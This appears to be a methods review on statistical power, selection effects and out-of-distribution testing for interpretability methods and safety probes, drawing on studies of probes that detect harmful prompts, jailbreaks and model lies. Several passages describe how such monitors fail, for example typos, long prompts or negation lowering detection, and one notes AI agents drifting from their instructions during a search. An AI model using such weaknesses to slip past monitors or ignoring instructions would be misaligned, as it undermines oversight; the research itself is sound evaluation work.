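For a two-sided test at the 5% level, 7.8 replaces 6.2. In both cases, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many models.

The published intervals for car-buying models imply a standard deviation of about 19.9 points for RelP's scores and 17.7 for the final variant's. The standard deviation of the paired differences depends on the correlation r between the two methods' scores.

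| Correlation r | s (points) | Models to detect two points | Models to detect one point | Smallest gain detectable with 80 models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.7 | about 120 | about 470 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 12.1 | about 225 | about 900 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 16.9 | about 440 | about 1,770 | 4.7 |
| 0 (unpaired) | 26.6 | about 1,100 | about 4,400 | 7.4 |

These calculations assume 80% power, independent models and the same mix of depths as in Pando. With the 80 car-buying models that Zhong and colleagues used, a true two-point gain would be significant about 66% of the time if the correlation r is 0.9 and 44% of the time if it is 0.8. In their log of the coding agent's search, the gains attributed to some individual changes are only 0.6 to 0.8 points. Detecting a 0.6-point gain would take about 1,300 models if r is 0.9, and the agent's main development set had 40.

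Averaging repeated runs can reduce the number of models needed by shrinking the part of s² that comes from prediction noise. At a correlation of 0.8, if GPT-5.1's randomness accounts for nearly all of s², averaging five runs would cut the number of models needed to detect a two-point gain from 225 to about 45. If the randomness is only 3 points per model, the number would fall only to about 200.

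By Wang's rule, the paired variance s² for right-or-wrong items is roughly p(1 − p), where p is accuracy. At 80% accuracy this is 0.16, so detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about 2,500 independent items, and a one-point gain takes about 9,900. With the 50 questions in one of MIB's multiple-choice sets, the smallest gain detectable at that power is about 14 points.

Published figures for detectable differences don't always account for statistical power. Wang's figure of 8 points for a paired comparison on HumanEval is the observed difference that gives p < 0.05. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true difference must be about 11 points. Miller does account for power and calculates that detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, but correcting the variance error mentioned earlier reduces this to about 730.

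When items are clustered, n in the formula is the number of clusters. In Kaplan's study, similarity among paraphrases of the same question made the variance of a comparison up to three times as large.

Scores near the ceiling vary less, so small changes are easier to detect, but there is less room to improve. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points when the model gave the desired answer 95% of the time. When it did so 63 to 85% of the time, the shift had to be at least 6.5 to 11 points to be detected.

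Some scores, such as the area under MIB's faithfulness curve, have no simple formula for how much data is needed to detect a gain. For these, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends simulation. Researchers assume a true gain and a realistic amount of noise, generate thousands of artificial datasets, run the planned test on each, and count how often the test detects the gain.

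The noise estimate can come from earlier data. Card and colleagues found that, for models submitted to the reading-comprehension test SQuAD 2.0, how often two models agreed on the validation data almost perfectly predicted how often they agreed on the test data. Pando's cached results could similarly provide s for many pairs of methods before anyone trains new models.

The gain in the formula should be the smallest one that matters, not the one observed in a finished study. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed gain. Power calculated that way adds no information beyond the p-value, since a result exactly at the significance threshold always gives a calculated power of about 50%, whatever the true gain is.

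### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A study with low power is likely to miss a real gain, and any significant gain it does find is likely to be an overestimate. With 80 Pando models and a correlation of 0.8, an observed gain must exceed 2.2 points to be significant. If the true gain is one point, every significant positive estimate is therefore more than double the true gain.

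The next table gives the average size of the significant estimates under the same assumptions.

| True gain (points) | Models | Chance of a significant result | Average significant estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 19% | 3.0 |
| 1 | 240 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 900 | 80% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 44% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 240 | 82% | 2.3 |

With 80 models, statistically significant estimates of the gain are about the same whether the true gain is one point or two, so they are little help in judging its size. When the true gain is one point, the worse method scores higher in about 4% of the significant results.

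A statistically significant estimate can exaggerate the true effect (a Type M, or magnitude, error) or have the wrong sign (a Type S error). In a low-power example from *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016), significant estimates were on average five times the true effect, and 6% had the wrong sign.

Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many language benchmarks were too small to reliably detect the gains researchers reported on them. In GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, the MRPC task asks whether two sentences mean the same thing and had 1,725 test items. They estimated that a new model would need to beat the best existing one by 1.6 points for 80% power, while the average published improvement was 0.6. They also estimated that only 46% of the published improvements they reviewed came from comparisons with adequate power. QQP, a similar task, had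 about 391,000 items, enough to detect a gain of 0.1 points, and its average improvement was 0.4.

Kaplan provides a recent example of an estimate shrinking. In a preliminary run, finetuning a model on harmful medical advice reduced its rate of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest by about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest for further study partly because the effect was large, wrote new questions, and found a drop of 12 points. The preliminary interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so chance alone could explain the difference between the two estimates, but we should expect some shrinkage when a trait is chosen partly for its large effect.

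A significant result from a small study can still be good evidence that a gain exists. But its estimate of the gain's size is a poor basis for deciding whether the gain is worthwhile or for planning the next study. If researchers use an exaggerated estimate to choose the next sample size, the new study will also be too small.

### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

Pando's SAE-based method scores 74.9% without explanations, against 75.0% for the black-box baseline. The difference isn't significant, but if the scores are independent, its 90% interval is −0.1 ± 3.3 points, which includes a gain of three points.

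An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Researchers fix a margin in advance, such as two points, and conclude that two methods are practically equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one ruling out a gain larger than the margin and the other ruling out a loss that large.

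The result for the SAE-based method depends on the correlation with the baseline. At 0.5 the interval is about −2.4 to +2.2, so the test narrowly fails. At 0.8 it is about −1.6 to +1.4, so the test succeeds for a margin of two points but not for one. If the methods really are equally good, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires

n ≈ 8.6 · s²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the margin. At a correlation of 0.8, that is about 400 models for two points and 1,600 for one.

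In Pando's other two setups, the SAE-based method also trails the baseline, by 1.0 points in the faithful setup and 0.1 in the unfaithful setup. Zhong and colleagues trained separate models for each setup, so the three differences can be averaged as independent estimates. The average is −0.4 points, with a 90% interval of about −2.3 to +1.5 even if the two methods' scores are uncorrelated within each setup. An average gain of two points is therefore unlikely, though a gain in only one setup remains possible.

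Zhong and colleagues also tested the SAE information without relying on GPT-5.1's guesses. On the car-buying models, they counted how often the descriptions of influential SAE features mentioned each field, and checked whether the count predicted which fields were in the rule. The AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance, against 0.90 for RelP's scores. This supports the view that these descriptions contain little useful information about the rule. Another way of selecting or describing features might work better, so the result doesn't show that SAEs are useless in general.

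The paper's abstract describes the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing as giving "no reliable benefit", which is fair because none of them consistently beats the baseline. The stronger claim of "no benefit" would require a stated margin and an interval that excludes every gain above that margin.

If researchers didn't fix a margin in advance, they can report how large an effect would still be consistent with their data. Kaplan does this by giving the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Finetuning on data that was 75% harmful appeared to have no effect when the model could reason before answering, and the range for self-interest was ±3 points. In several other comparisons with no detectable change, Kaplan couldn't rule out a shift of 5 points.

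Even a narrow range applies only to the conditions tested. With reasoning switched off, the same finetuned model gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions 30 points less often than a model finetuned on correct advice. Reasoning had hidden part of this difference by raising both models' scores close to the maximum. Similarly, two interpretability methods that score 97% on Pando's depth-1 rules could be equivalent there by any reasonable margin and still differ considerably at depth 3.

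## Allowing for the number of methods and variants tried

The calculations so far treat each comparison as if the researchers had planned it before seeing any scores. But the coding agent's final variant is in Pando's results because it scored highest in a search through 78 versions. The highest of several scores tends to be too high because luck usually contributed to it, a bias called the selection effect.

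### How large the selection effect can be

Suppose all 78 variants were exactly as good as RelP, and the agent scored each one on 40 models. If a variant's scores correlate at 0.9 with RelP's, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, as calculated earlier. The standard error of each variant's lead is then 8.7/√40, or about 1.4 points.

The highest of 78 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant would appear about 3.3 points ahead, whereas a variant chosen in advance would show no lead on average. There is also a 98% chance that at least one variant's 90% interval would lie entirely above zero.

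But the variants weren't independent. The agent usually built a new variant by editing an earlier one, and it compared them all with the same RelP scores. Noise that all the variants share moves their leads up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one ranks first. If the leads of any two variants have correlation c, the selection effect shrinks by a factor of √(1 − c). The table gives the best variant's average lead, in points, when none is truly better than RelP.

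| Variants tried | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 78 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 2,500 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

The selection effect grows slowly with the number of variants tried, so a rough count is enough. It depends much more on the size of the test set, since four times as many test models would halve every number in the table.

These figures are only a guide, because some variants really were better than others. If the variants' true leads varied as much as the noise did, the best of 78 independent variants would appear 4.7 points ahead, and about half of that lead would be real. The agent also tested some variants on far fewer than 40 models, so luck had more influence on those results.

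### Pando's automated search

Zhong and colleagues gave the coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, three ways to score a variant. A quick test on 4 models took about 4 minutes, a fuller test on 40 models took about 35 minutes, and a holdout test used 66 models that the agent had not seen. All three tests used car-buying models that gave no explanations.

The agent's starting method, which combined plain gradients with the model's own words after "yes, because" or "no, because", scored 78.0%. Over 25.5 hours, the agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including several that used SAE features or attention weights. One accepted change, credited with 0.6 points, was a two-line instruction telling GPT-5.1 to start with a simple rule.

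The first accepted step replaced plain gradients with RelP and gained 0.8 points. It came five minutes into the search, when there had been time only for a quick test on four models. With so few models, the standard error of a difference is about 4.4 points even at a correlation of 0.9, so the gain is very weak evidence of an improvement unless the agent measured it again later. RelP's 1.8-point lead over plain gradients in the main study is much better evidence for the same change. The agent soon noticed how noisy the quick test was, switched to the 40-model test, and eventually ran several rounds of it for each variant.

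The ±0.5% on the final score of 83.4% probably comes from these repeated rounds, and it is far too narrow to include variation between models. If it is the standard deviation of a single round, the difference between two variants tested once each has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A change with no effect would then appear to gain at least 0.7 points about one time in six.

More rounds reduce this noise, but a variant can still be reliably better on those 40 models without being better on any others. A search that keeps whatever scores highest on those models will favour such variants.

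It therefore matters whether the final comparison with RelP reused the search models, but Zhong and colleagues don't say. RelP's score in that comparison matches its result on the main study's 80 car-buying models, so the comparison evidently used those. The search used 40 models and another 66 unseen ones, 106 in total, so at least 26 must have come from outside those 80. Any number of the 40 could still be among the 80. Zhong and colleagues have released more than 1,000 finetuned models, and a list of the 40 used in the search would settle the question.

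If all 40 were included, half of the final sample was used to choose the winner, and about half of the selection effect would carry over. That would be 1.7 points if the variants were independent and 0.7 if c is 0.8, compared with a reported gain of two points. The 66-model holdout set would be a fairer test. The agent evaluated on it only twice, after 35 experiments and at the end, and did not use the results to guide its search, but the paper's account of the search does not report either score.

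The project's website reports a smaller gain than the paper does. On the website, Zhong and colleagues give averages over all three scenarios of 82.3% for the searched variant and 81.7% for RelP. These figures seem to count the ten revealed examples as correct predictions, since adjusting the paper's scores for the other methods in this way gives the website's scores. Without this adjustment, the searched variant would lead by about 0.7 points, compared with an average of 1.6 in the paper. The reason for the difference is unclear.

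In a recap of the project, Zhong and colleagues write that the search performed "very similar to mere RelP". They take this as mild evidence that Pando is a good target for research, because prompt-tuning alone doesn't raise the score much. That seems reasonable, since 78 attempts gained at most two points.

Selection also affects Pando's main results, because Zhong and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants and reported the best from each family. This favours families with many variants, such as the SAE-based methods. On the 160 car and film models without explanations, five SAE-based variants scored between 72.3% and 74.5%, against 74.0% for the black-box baseline. If all five were as good as the baseline, and their scores correlated with its scores at 0.8, the best would appear up to 1.3 points ahead by luck. The best variant was only 0.5 points ahead, so the negative result for SAEs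 is stronger than it looks.

### Choosing among seeds and architectures

Training the same probe from different random starting values, or seeds, can give quite different results. In their study of probes for detecting cyber-attack requests to Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error, and reported its error on separate test data. Because every design had the same number of seeds, none gained an advantage from extra attempts.

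Choosing the seed on the test data would have been misleading. The attention probe, a standard design that learns which words to weight most heavily, had a weighted test error of 3.5% with the seed chosen on validation data and 1.8% with the seed that did best on the test data. Reporting the second seed would have moved this baseline from the middle of the table to first place, ahead of all the new designs and the Gemini models used as classifiers. Some of that seed's advantage may be real, but the test data alone can't show how much.

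Choosing a seed on validation data gave a modest benefit. Compared with using the seed with the median validation error, it lowered test error by an average of 0.8 points across designs. The median reduction was 0.3 points, and one design got slightly worse.

Kramár and colleagues also repeated the choice of seed in each bootstrap resample, selecting the seed with the lowest validation error and recording its test error. This shows how much the result would vary if someone trained another 100 seeds and chose again. An ordinary bootstrap tends to pick the same seed repeatedly, so for their 95% intervals they fitted a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test errors and drew 20,000 synthetic sets of seeds from it. They describe these intervals as relatively wide but show them only as error bars, without printing the widths.

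The intervals for the probes leave out variation from the choice of test prompts. One group of 812 harmless prompts makes up nearly 40% of the weight in the error measure, and one of the best probes raised false alarms on about 14 of them. Chance variation in that count alone gives the overall error a standard error of about 0.2 points. That is larger than the 0.11-point gap between the two leading designs discussed earlier, although some of this noise would cancel in a paired comparison. The intervals for the language-model classifiers include test-set noise but leave out variation between runs, so the two kinds of error bar on the chart measure different things.

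One of the leading designs came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the ones that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe architectures, starting from the attention probe. The final architecture beat the attention probe in more than 96% of bootstrap resamples and the simple linear probes in all of them.

Those percentages account for the choice of seed but not for the search through 2,500 architectures. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in the search came from "climbing randomness", as some seeds happened to do well on the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising. The gain was smaller on test data than in the search scores. The team reduced the problem by training each candidate with several seeds.

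Because AlphaEvolve mostly received feedback from validation data, selection should not have inflated the test score much. But the feedback also included some long prompts of a kind otherwise kept for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the architecture also did well with another model on public datasets. But its median AUC on those datasets was almost identical to the attention probe's, so those results don't confirm its lead. The public datasets also don't test performance on the long prompts that the new designs were meant to handle.

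### An untouched test set

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen method once on data that nobody used in the search. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, did this after AI agents ran three searches for better ways to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth. The agents ran 661 experiments on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches ended, and scored the winners on them once. The table gives each winner's error as a multiple of the error from simply averaging the forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements.

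| Search | Experiments | Error on search data | Error on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three gains shrank, and the third became a loss. Two winners still beat the best methods from the earlier study Shin built on. But with only 36 quarters of later data, none of the improvements over simple averaging was statistically significant. The economy also changed after 2016, so selection doesn't explain all of the shrinkage. Shin adds that a language model's training may have included information about the later period, even if its working files contain no data from it.

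Data reserved this way can't be used in the search, and they no longer count as untouched once someone uses the result to make another change. There also need to be enough of them. With Pando's 66 holdout models and a correlation of 0.9, the 90% interval for a gain would be about ±1.8 points, so a two-point gain would be barely distinguishable from zero.

Researchers without spare data can repeat the selection inside a bootstrap, as Kramár and colleagues did with seeds. For Pando, researchers would resample the 40 search models, find the best of the 78 variants on that sample, and score that variant on the models left out. This requires every variant's score on every model, including the discarded ones. The bootstrap also can't replay the search itself, because a different early result would have led the agent to write different variants later.

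### Corrections for multiple comparisons

Researchers who report many comparisons can require stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 78 variants at the 5% level, the p-value must be below 0.00064, which requires a lead of about 3.4 standard errors, or 4.7 points in the 40-model example. Detecting a real two-point gain with 80% power would then take about 340 models at a correlation of 0.9, compared with about 150 for a single planned comparison.

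Holm's correction gives the same protection against even one false positive but can detect more real differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A false-discovery correction is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the k smallest as significant.

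Suppose five comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.20. At the 0.05 level, one is significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, suits a search for promising ideas that someone will test again. Holm is better when each result will be reported as a finding. Neither corrects the winning method's estimated gain, which is still too large on average.

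Simultaneous intervals show the size of each difference. A bootstrap version calculates all the differences in each resample, divides how far each one falls from its original estimate by its standard error, and records the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual 1.96 as the multiplier for every interval. The multiplier would be about 3.4 for 72 independent comparisons, and smaller for correlated ones.

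Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, used both approaches. They trained probes to detect when an AI agent makes a wrong call to an external tool, and compared them with three simple measures of the model's uncertainty. They made 72 comparisons across three models, four conditions and two accuracy metrics. After Holm's correction, applied separately to each metric, six differences were significant, all favouring the simple measures for one model under one kind of attack. However, 22 of the 72 simultaneous intervals excluded zero.

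This is surprising, since the intervals allow for all 72 comparisons at once, while each Holm correction allows for only 36. The cause must be in the underlying tests. Bhandari and Lingthep compute their p-values by randomly swapping the probe's scores with the other measure's, one task at a time. If the two sets of scores are on different scales, swapping them scrambles the rankings and could make real differences harder to detect, though the paper doesn't say whether they were rescaled. The bootstrap intervals could also be somewhat too narrow. The six differences are well supported, but the other intervals that exclude zero are weaker evidence.

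### Fixing the comparison in advance

Researchers who name one method, one baseline and one metric before seeing the results don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. Naming them in advance doesn't reduce statistical power, but it rules out switching to a better measure later.

The choice of error weights can change a ranking. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on missed attacks once, because probes chosen with the original weight missed too many. They report results under both weightings. With the final weights, the AlphaEvolve probe has an error of 2.53% and the attention probe 3.53%. With the original weights, the attention probe is slightly ahead, at 0.94% against 0.96%. AlphaEvolve's lead therefore depends on the change in weights, although the change had a sensible practical reason.

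Researchers can't specify every variant in an automated search in advance, but they can fix the data and scoring code and log every attempt. Shin kept the data and scoring code fixed by letting each agent edit only one file. The log also showed changes that would not have been visible from the final score. The agents had instructions not to combine the original method with others, but all three eventually moved towards broader methods as progress became harder.

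### How much test-set reuse has distorted rankings

The best-known evidence comes from image classification, where researchers had compared models on the same test sets for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new images for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, but the models ranked in largely the same order. Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the old test sets. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly see their scores on part of the test data.

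These results are less reassuring for interpretability benchmarks, which are often far smaller. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points, and even the best of 1,000 independent but useless variants would appear to lead by only about 0.6 points. With 40 Pando models, the best of just five such variants would appear to lead by 1.6 points on average.

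Evidence on AI agents is more limited. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning tasks, with unlimited submissions scored on validation data and a hidden test set. Average hidden-test scores kept rising throughout, so optimising the validation score didn't cancel out real progress. In one example, though, the hidden score fell when the agent switched to a submission with a better validation score. Models that submitted more often did not score higher on the hidden tests (correlation −0.26), but Bespoke Labs compared too few models to estimate that relationship well.

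## Choosing held-out and out-of-distribution tests

An untouched test set corrects for selection, but it only shows how a method performs on the kind of data it contains. To claim that a gain transfers, researchers need to test on data that differ from the development data. The difference can be as small as a few typing errors or as large as a different language model.

### Six levels of separation

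The table lists six ways in which test data can be new, roughly from the easiest for a method to the hardest.

| What is new | What a gain on such data can support | How the development data can leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The gain holds on more data of the same kind | Duplicates, or items from one source on both sides of the split |
| Wording | The gain doesn't depend on particular phrasing | Paraphrases that keep the same giveaway words or format |
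| Scenarios or topics | The gain isn't tied to one subject | One template behind all the topics |
| Datasets | The gain holds on data that other people collected | Datasets that copy from each other or share a source |
| Model behaviour | The method detects a general property, such as deception, and not one form of it | The same instruction prompting the behaviour in both sets |
| Models | The gain isn't a quirk of one network | Close relatives of the development model, or settings tuned on the new one |

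A single test can combine several levels. Pando's film models, for example, are newly finetuned networks for new scenarios, but they share a base model, a rule generator and a set of GPT-5.1 prompts with the car-buying models.

### New items, wording and topics

A high score on new items from the training datasets doesn't show that a probe will do as well on a new dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to tell harmless prompts from malicious ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In five-fold cross-validation, with prompts from all the datasets shuffled together, the probe's AUC was 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained on the other 17, the AUC fell to 0.912. For three other models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

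The shuffled test was easy because a probe could do well just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so the dataset is often enough to tell whether a prompt is malicious. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the source dataset 89% of the time.

Related items cause a similar problem. Bhandari and Lingthep, who tested probes on the tool calls of AI agents, kept all the steps of a task in the same fold, including those recorded while the agent was under attack. A random split could have put one step of a task in the training set and the next in the test set.

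Small changes in wording can make a probe miss many more attacks. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors near the end of each message. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the errors reduced the share of attacks caught by a linear probe that reads only the end of the message from 97.4% to 85.4%. Probes that read more of the message lost less than one percentage point. A small neural network averaged over all the words lost the least, at 0.3 points. But when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, that probe lost 16.8 points, more than any other.

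Negation can reverse a probe's answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes on simple true and false statements, and probes on layer 4 separate them almost perfectly. On negated versions, however, probes on layers 4 to 10 have an AUC near 0, meaning they rank false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes on the middle layers work on both. Testing only on the original statements would give no reason to choose a middle layer over layer 4.

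New topics are a weak test if everything else stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a model's lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about science or history with an AUC of 1.000 in all six pairings. But all three subjects used the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin's procedure is called leave-one-dataset-out testing. David and colleagues repeated it with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, training five kinds of probe on 28 datasets at a time and testing on the one left out. The linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation, but its mean AUC was 0.814 on the held-out datasets. The best of the five, an attention probe, averaged 0.918 in the same test.

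These means cover only seven of the 29 datasets because AUC needs both malicious and harmless prompts, and the other 22 contain only one kind. For those, researchers can only count how many attacks the probe catches, or how many harmless prompts it lets through, at a fixed threshold.

The fall from 0.998 also combines the effect of distribution shift with a change in how the AUC is calculated. The cross-validation AUC comes from ranking prompts from all 29 datasets together, which includes many easy comparisons, such as a Python exercise against a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training). Each held-out AUC comes from ranking prompts within one dataset, which is probably harder even without any shift. The held-out means also come from only seven datasets, whose spread implies a 90% interval of about ±0.04 for the attention probe's mean and ±0.12 for the linear probe's.

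The results varied far more between datasets than between probes. On one set of harmless tool-use conversations, every probe wrongly flagged at least 97% of the prompts. On another tool-use set, the attention probe correctly passed 99.5% of the prompts, while the linear probe passed 7.3%.

An average over such uneven results can depend on a single dataset. Over all the held-out prompts, the attention probe was 81.0% accurate, one point ahead of a linear probe that averages the last 16 tokens (words or word fragments). Based on the published accuracy on each dataset, the linear probe would be 1.4 points ahead without the second tool-use set, which has only 3% of the prompts.

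Leave-one-dataset-out testing works only if the training data contains no dataset closely related to the test set. David and colleagues list the same source repository for two of their sets of Python tasks, so when either set was held out, the probes had probably trained on some similar tasks. All five probes passed at least 99% of the prompts in both sets. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in other datasets. All of these prompts were harmless, so the held-out scores on harmless prompts are somewhat inflated.

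Fomin also held out whole categories. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, the probe detected 71% of the requests, but when both were missing from training, it detected 45%. The 71% figure is more relevant if a deployed probe will face new examples of known attacks, and the 45% figure is more relevant if it will face a kind of attack that nobody has collected yet.

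### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-attack probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, because a product has to handle both and training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The table shows where they used each kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless, everyday | yes | yes | yes |
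| Short, harmless, about security | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn, harmless, about security | yes | no | yes |
| Long, harmless, about code | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | no | no | yes |

Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one split. The everyday prompts for training came from one Google product and the rest from another, with coding prompts excluded from validation and used exclusively for testing. They made the validation and test data different on purpose, so that nobody could set a probe's threshold on the distribution used to test it. But the wrong kind of validation data can also lead to a poor choice, and they suspect that a better mix would have helped them pick better training seeds.

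The test rows aren't fully independent. The long harmless prompts contain the same coding requests as the short test prompts, with code repositories added, and the jailbreak rows reuse the short test attacks.

The next table gives error rates in percent for a selection of methods. The weighted error covers all nine kinds of prompt.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Weighted error |
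|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax (sums the highest token scores) | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention (best window of ten tokens) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
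| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

Averaging a probe's token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens dilute the attack's scores. The long harmless prompts have over 900,000 tokens on average, and in a prompt that long, a 100-token attack is about 1/9,000 of the text. Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. The rolling attention probe averages scores over short windows and then takes the highest average, which keeps both missed attacks and false alarms low.

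Whether an attention probe or a MultiMax probe catches more attacks depends on prompt length. On short everyday prompts, both raise false alarms 0.3% of the time, and the attention probe misses fewer attacks. On long prompts, the attention probe misses 88% of attacks and MultiMax misses almost none. A benchmark of short prompts would have favoured the attention probe, which would be the right choice if the product only received short prompts.

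### Sparse-autoencoder probes under shift

Researchers hoped that probes built on SAE features would transfer well, because a probe that uses a few features, each standing for a concept, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by training each probe on the original data and testing it on 300 shifted examples. They used eight shifted datasets. Two were harder versions of language tests, three were translated into another language, and three had names altered or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters.

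The comparison on each dataset was between ordinary logistic regression and a single SAE probe, because validation data from the original distribution could not show which of several SAE probes would do best after the shift. Logistic regression generally did better, as it had without a shift, where SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. The eight test sets are too small to show which method is better on an individual dataset when the scores are close. With 300 examples split evenly between two classes, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02.

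The failure shows up in one feature, which detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also asked a language model to remove features that looked irrelevant. This raised the AUC on two of three tasks by 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

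In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes for harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts from one harmful and one harmless dataset. Some prompts included jailbreaks, and some were harmful requests edited to be innocent, for example by asking how many words the request contains. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and edits. Where they had a choice, the researchers used the weaker jailbreaks for training to make the test harder.

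A linear probe still scored an AUC of 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. Probes on about 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features matched it on familiar data but were distinctly worse on the OOD set. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations reconstructed from all the SAE features. Their AUC was lower than that of probes on the original activations by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 on the OOD set, a drop about 27 times as large.

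Here, a difference too small to notice on familiar data became clear after a distribution shift. The test couldn't have shown a clear advantage for SAE probes, though, because the linear probe's score was already nearly perfect. The linear probe's success also depended on clean data. In an early version of the dataset, only the harmless examples contained questions. Smith and colleagues discovered this by inspecting SAE features and removed the difference.

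An out-of-distribution score depends on the shift being tested. Smith and colleagues' linear probe was nearly perfect on new jailbreaks and datasets, while Fomin's detected only 43% of HarmBench's harmful requests when that dataset was held out. The two studies used different models and metrics, so their results don't show which probe was better.

### New model behaviour

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe that recognises one kind of falsehood also recognises others. They trained separate linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own type, and the probes transferred well between types.

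They then tested the probes on two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science and maths questions, repeated each one with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. In the other dataset, each statement followed an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectations. The probes' AUC was about 0.55 on both datasets, close to guessing.

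A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so the model's activations contain a signal that is common to every kind of lie and that the narrower probes missed. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind, so its success is no evidence that it would detect a kind missing from its training data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports poor transfer even between ordinary question-answering tasks and concludes that each task has its own truth direction. Ying and colleagues' joint probe counts against that conclusion, since a shared direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer.

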